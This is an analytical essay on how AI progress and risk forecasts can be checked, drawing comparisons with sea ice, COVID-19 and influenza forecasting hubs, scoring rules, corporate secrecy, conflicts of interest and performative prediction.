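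Organisers can make forecasts of AI incident counts easier to check by specifying the database, the definition of an incident and the date on which they will take the count. That date should be some months after the year ends, because many incidents are discovered late. Organisers could also search the same sources with the same rules every year, and publish that count beside the full one. If the full count triples while the count from the fixed sources stays level, better reporting is a likely reason.

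Small counts also vary by chance. If incidents are independent and forecasters expect 25, the actual count will typically differ by about five, so a count of 30 is weak evidence for or against their forecast. In practice the variation will often be larger, because one faulty AI model with many users can cause dozens of incidents at once.

### Can intermediate questions help?

A good record on minor incidents doesn't make someone a good judge of catastrophes, which may have different causes. Forecasters can instead look for intermediate questions, about events that people can check within a few years and that should change their estimate of the larger risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, another of the institute's projects, brought together 22 people to look for the intermediate questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds. The worried participants put the chance of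 an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

How much an answer should change a forecast follows from the rules of probability. If $C$ is the catastrophe and $Q$ is the intermediate event, then

$$P(C) = P(C \mid Q)\,P(Q) + P(C \mid \text{not } Q)\,[1 - P(Q)]$$

The biology study's median risk forecasts were 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the virologists by early 2026. A single expert who held both views could have given AI at most a 20% chance of doing so, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. If the expert gave it a 10% chance, the risk if AI failed would be about 0.17%. An intermediate question is most useful when, as here, the answer would change the risk estimate several-fold, and it also helps if the answer isn't nearly certain in advance.

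After o3's result, this expert should have raised the estimate fivefold. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed their own panel some months later, its median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. These were different people, and some may not have known about o3. But experts may also overestimate how much a hypothetical test result would worry them, then find reasons to think it matters less once it arrives.

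The laboratory trial gives some support for using intermediate questions. When 65 of the forecasters learned its result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts became noticeably closer together. More than half changed their estimates after one experiment, while the tournament's participants hardly changed theirs in four months of argument. However, the forecasters also saw each other's estimates, so they may have converged partly by copying, and their closer forecasts are not necessarily more accurate.

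The main argument against relying on such questions is that nobody can check the last step, from their answers to the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose two people agree that AI will soon help novices in the laboratory, but one thinks this makes an epidemic ten times as likely as the other does. No number of trials would settle their disagreement. A reassuring answer can also mislead. The trial tested novices, so it provides little evidence about what AI could do for a trained biologist, and some dangers might come without warning. And if a worrying answer leads to better safeguards, the absence of a catastrophe afterwards won't show that the worry was mistaken.

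Those are reasons to treat intermediate questions as partial evidence, and to make people commit to an interpretation before they see the answer. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to do this for a repeat of the trial with newer AI models. The forecasters expected 7% of the group with AI to complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If 25% succeeded, compared with 5% of those without AI, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If a repeat trial gets that result, it will be easy to check whether the forecasters raise their estimates as they said they would.

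## Where does the comparison between weather and AI fail?

The comparison is weakest because AI companies keep many of the relevant facts private and because forecasts of AI can change what companies, investors and governments do. AI forecasters also lack a physical theory, have few outcomes to learn from and must keep replacing their tests, but seasonal and epidemic forecasters have coped with milder versions of these problems. Epidemic forecasting is in some ways a closer comparison than sea ice forecasting, because people react to a predicted epidemic in ways that can change its course.

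### Physics and trends

A weather model solves equations for air, water and heat that hold in any year. Nobody has such equations for AI progress, so forecasters extend trends and use judgement. But physical equations don't always give forecasters much advantage. Statistical sea ice models forecast total September extent about as well as dynamical models, which solve such equations. Similarly, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that the best models of US deaths included some that simulated how the disease spreads and others that mostly extended patterns in the data.

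Knowing the physics probably helps forecasters more when conditions go beyond anything in the record. Dynamical models, which simulate the physics, did better than statistical ones in the two Antarctic summers when sea ice reached record lows. AI forecasters face unprecedented conditions nearly every year.

The closest thing AI forecasters have to a physical law concerns pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the second stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it is a poor guide to the finished model. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and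 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

### Few outcomes

Weather forecasters see a new outcome every day, while AI passes a given milestone once. Seasonal forecasters also have few outcomes, and their experience is not very encouraging. If forecast errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve, the standard error of an RMSE estimated from $N$ outcomes is roughly

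$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{2N}}$$

The Sea Ice Outlook's June median had an RMSE of 0.48 million square kilometres over 15 summers, with a standard error of about 0.09 million and a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.74 million. That interval includes damped persistence's RMSE of 0.6 million. Comparing the two on the same summers is more precise, because they share much of their error. But even if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, a difference of this size would take about 30 summers to become statistically significant.

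AI forecasters can partly make up for the shortage of outcomes by asking about many benchmarks. The outcomes won't be independent, since a year of fast progress makes most of the forecasts too low. Suppose 20 forecasts come due in one year and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, their squares have a correlation of 0.25, and the 20 outcomes give as much information about the typical error as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.25), or about 3.5, independent ones. Between four and five such years would give as much information as the Outlook's 15 summers. So the shortage of outcomes is a serious objection to forecasts of distant milestones, but not to yearly forecasts of test scores.

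### Tests that get replaced

September ice extent means much the same now as it did in 1979, even though the satellites have changed, whereas AI tests soon become too easy to be useful. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores, which had reached about 90% by 2025.

Epidemic forecasters have had to replace a target too. FluSight is an influenza forecasting contest that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run since 2013. Teams originally forecast the rate of outpatient visits for flu-like illness. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the pandemic changed who went to a doctor and COVID-19 causes similar symptoms, so the organisers switched to hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza in the 2021–22 season. The contest continued after the change, and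 *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that 38 models had enough forecasts for CDC to evaluate in the 2024–25 season.

AI researchers can also link old tests to new ones, as Epoch AI does in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. But FluSight's new target, hospital admissions, was arguably better than its old one because admissions matter in themselves. An AI benchmark is only a proxy for what people care about, and a harder benchmark isn't necessarily a closer proxy.

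### What outsiders cannot see

AI companies hide important facts from forecasters, usually for competitive reasons. Sea ice forecasters may lack good measurements of ice thickness, but not because anyone is hiding them. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. Half the models in the dataset she discusses have no estimate at all, and almost none of the past year's leading models have one.

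Errors of this kind can mislead forecasters about where progress comes from. Suppose that matching a new AI model with the old methods would have taken 100 times the computing power used for its predecessor. If outsiders believe the company used 50 times as much, they will attribute a twofold gain to better algorithms. If it actually used five times as much, the gain from algorithms was twentyfold. Forecasters who believe the higher estimate of computing power will expect progress to slow when chips or electricity run short, and they may be badly wrong.

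The same problem affects the estimate behind several of November's shorter forecasts, METR's finding that AI itself caused about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half, using a model in which

$$\text{speed of progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research computing power}^{0.45}$$

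If AI triples effective labour and computing power stays the same, research speeds up 1.8-fold. If the company also triples its research computing power, research speeds up threefold. Someone who observes the threefold speed-up needs to know the computing power to work out how much of the speed-up came from AI labour. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points out that METR could publish almost none of the relevant data.

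Companies also have AI models that outsiders cannot test. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's index in November, while its best released model scored 179.4. That gap equals about three months of progress at the trend of 29 points a year that dprkay cites.

A forecaster can extend a trend in public scores without knowing the causes of progress, and the simple time-horizon trends have done reasonably well. But a public trend also depends on when companies release their models. If they started to delay releases by six months, public scores would rise more slowly even though AI's abilities were improving as fast as before.

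Secrecy is also diminishing. OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Forecasters could use such figures if companies published them on a fixed schedule, but so far companies decide what to disclose and when.

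### Forecasters with a stake in the answer

People who forecast AI often work for AI companies, invest in them or campaign about them. Dean and Larsen, for example, helped write the "AI 2027" scenario and have since published a plan for slowing AI development. These ties don't show that anyone's forecasts are dishonest. The belief that AI is advancing quickly may well have come first, since it gives people good reasons to work on AI, invest in it or try to slow it down.

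The usual remedy is to score people. Suppose a forecaster loses $R$ dollars times their Brier score, and gains $G$ dollars times the probability they state, because a higher number helps their employer or their cause. If they really believe the probability is $q$, their best answer is

$$p = q + \frac{G}{2R}$$

With $R$ = \$1,000 and $G$ = \$400, someone who believes 30% will say 50%. Raising the reward for accuracy to \$10,000 cuts the exaggeration from 20 percentage points to two. But nobody can pay the reward until the question resolves, so for a forecast about 2050, $R$ is close to zero in practice and the formula sets almost no limit on exaggeration. Conflicts of interest are therefore most harmful in the forecasts that are hardest to check.

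People can use forecasts to promote policies they already support, which may be less of a problem in weather forecasting than in epidemic forecasting. A forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) knew of people who wanted more vaccination and would promote it with any forecast of widespread disease, however ill-founded.

An AI company's interests can also be hard to read. Anthropic disclosed its computing power while arguing that the legal threshold for regulating models should be lowered to a tenth of the previous amount of training computing power. The company expects this change to affect it more than most of its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so its position seems less self-serving than it first sounds. Anthropic's comparison with OpenAI deserves more caution, because the index scores came from Claude's best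 internal settings but only from the public settings of OpenAI's models.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from universities, companies, government agencies and individuals. Each week, teams forecast the number of deaths one to four weeks ahead, and sometimes up to 20 weeks ahead. They gave 23 quantiles for each outcome, from the 1st percentile to the 99th, so the organisers could score the whole distribution.

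The main score, the weighted interval score, penalises ranges for being wide and for missing the outcome. For example, if a team's 50% range is 40 to 60 deaths and the outcome is 30, the penalty is 20 points for the range's width and another 40 for missing by ten, since each death outside a 50% range adds four points. The full score is a weighted average over all the team's ranges, plus a term for the median. The baseline was a form of persistence, with the latest week's count as its median and a spread based on past weekly changes.

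Cramer and colleagues scored 79 weeks of forecasts, up to October 2021, for the 28 models that had submitted often enough, including the baseline and the combined forecast. The combined forecast was a mean at first and a median from late July 2020. In the table, an error below 1 means a model did better than the baseline.

| Forecast | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
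| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |

The combined forecast was the most accurate overall, and 17 of the other 26 models also beat the baseline. The combined forecast was the best one less often than any other model's, but it ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time. This is a stronger result than the Outlook's, though the baseline was also weaker because persistence doesn't account for whether deaths are rising or falling, while damped persistence starts from a trend.

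Forecasts made four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those made one week ahead. The baseline's error grew even faster, so models tended to do better relative to it at longer lead times, with 19 beating it at four weeks but only 11 at one week. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors were three to four times as large as at one week.

The models did worst when the epidemic changed direction. They generally forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when deaths were falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time.

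COVID-19 cases were harder to forecast than deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states and territories. As cases surged in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half the outcomes fell inside the forecasts' 95% ranges. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021.

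Deaths are easier to forecast partly because they follow cases, so a forecaster can see a rise coming. AI has a similar early signal in the models that companies have built but not released. Outsiders mostly can't see this signal, so they are like someone forecasting deaths without knowing the number of cases.

### How the epidemic hubs have lasted

Shared software has helped these collections to continue and spread. *Hubverse* is a set of free tools and data formats that people from several hubs began to develop in 2022. Organisers can use it to check, combine and score submissions without writing new programs. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) counts nearly two dozen hubs that use it, including ones for health agencies in the United States, Europe, Australia and California.

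An open hub can also attract far more teams than a government can by contracting them. The US hub received case forecasts from 67 teams. Australia's government paid a few institutes, and their combined forecast included only three models on average. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* cites a US study that recommends at least four models.

CDC itself is less secure than it was. It had lost between a quarter and a third of its employees by the end of 2025, according to GPB (2026), a public broadcaster in Georgia. It still published an outlook for the 2025–26 respiratory season and updated it twice. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* finds that the combined peak in hospital admissions was within the expected range but that the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected.

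### Forecasts that change the outcome

Cramer and colleagues asked teams for unconditional forecasts, which should allow for every way people might behave. Most teams instead assumed a particular course of policy and behaviour, and only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that behaviour would change. If people stay at home in response to a frightening forecast, the forecast may turn out too high. Nobody has measured how often this happened. It can hardly have affected forecasts of deaths one week ahead, since most of the people who would die by then were already infected. Lead time matters for AI in the same way. A forecast of next month's benchmark scores will have very little effect, but a forecast for 2030 could affect how much people invest and which laws they pass.

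The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible, because people react to forecasts. Later economists replied that a forecast can still be correct after people react to it, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts. Suppose an outbreak has a 90% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers that chance by 0.8 points because people take extra precautions. A forecast of 90% would lower the true chance to 18%, but a forecast of 50% would be correct because the true chance would fall to 90 − 0.8 × 50 = 50%.

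Other forecasts pull the outcome towards themselves. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) represents this with the formula

$$\text{new probability} = \alpha \hat{p} + (1-\alpha)p$$

where $p$ is the probability before anyone publishes a forecast, $\hat{p}$ is the forecast and $\alpha$ is its influence. If an AI milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by some date, a forecast of 70% with an influence of 0.5 raises the chance to 50%, perhaps because investors pay for more computing power. The forecast was wrong, but it will look less wrong than it was.

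A good track record may not reveal these effects. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the outbreak example, a forecaster could do this by predicting 50% every time.

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), the authorities act whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%, and their action always works. Any forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak, and any forecast of 50% or less allows it. The solution is to forecast a 100% chance of an outbreak if the authorities don't act and a 0% chance if they do. Both forecasts are correct whatever the authorities decide.

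Real conditional forecasts have two weaknesses. A forecaster who exaggerates the dangers of a policy may persuade the government not to adopt it, and then the forecast is never scored. Governments would also be more likely to restrict AI after a period of alarming progress, so progress might be fast in the years with restrictions even if the restrictions slowed it. To separate the effect of the restrictions from the conditions that prompted them, a question must specify the state of AI when the policy begins.

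### Forecasting a slowdown

The 2026 proposals to slow AI development are a current example. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies move computing power away from research on AI's abilities, and gives an example in which this research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%.

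A rough calculation shows how much such a policy could change a forecast. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, METR's 27 hours becomes about 270 hours in a year. In Tadepalli's model, cutting research computing power from 66% to 20% of the total, with labour unchanged, slows progress to (20/66)^0.45, or 58%, of its previous speed. If the growth of time horizons slows by the same proportion, they will double every 6.2 months and reach about 100 hours in a year. The real effect could be larger, because AI researchers need computing power too, or smaller, if companies drop their least useful experiments first.

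A forecaster who thinks a slowdown is as likely as not could publish a single median between 100 and 270 hours, but publishing both numbers and the probability of a slowdown would be more informative. If the forecast of 270 hours then helped persuade governments to act, an outcome of 100 hours would not count against it. The AI Futures Project's November dates already have a condition of this kind, but someone would need to define a "substantial" slowdown before anyone could score them.

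Someone would also have to check whether the slowdown had happened, but only the companies and their auditors could see how much computing power went to research. If a limit depended on pretraining loss, companies would have a reason to change the measurement as well. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by adjusting the last part of pretraining, without weakening the finished model. Forecasters who relied on the same measurement would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.
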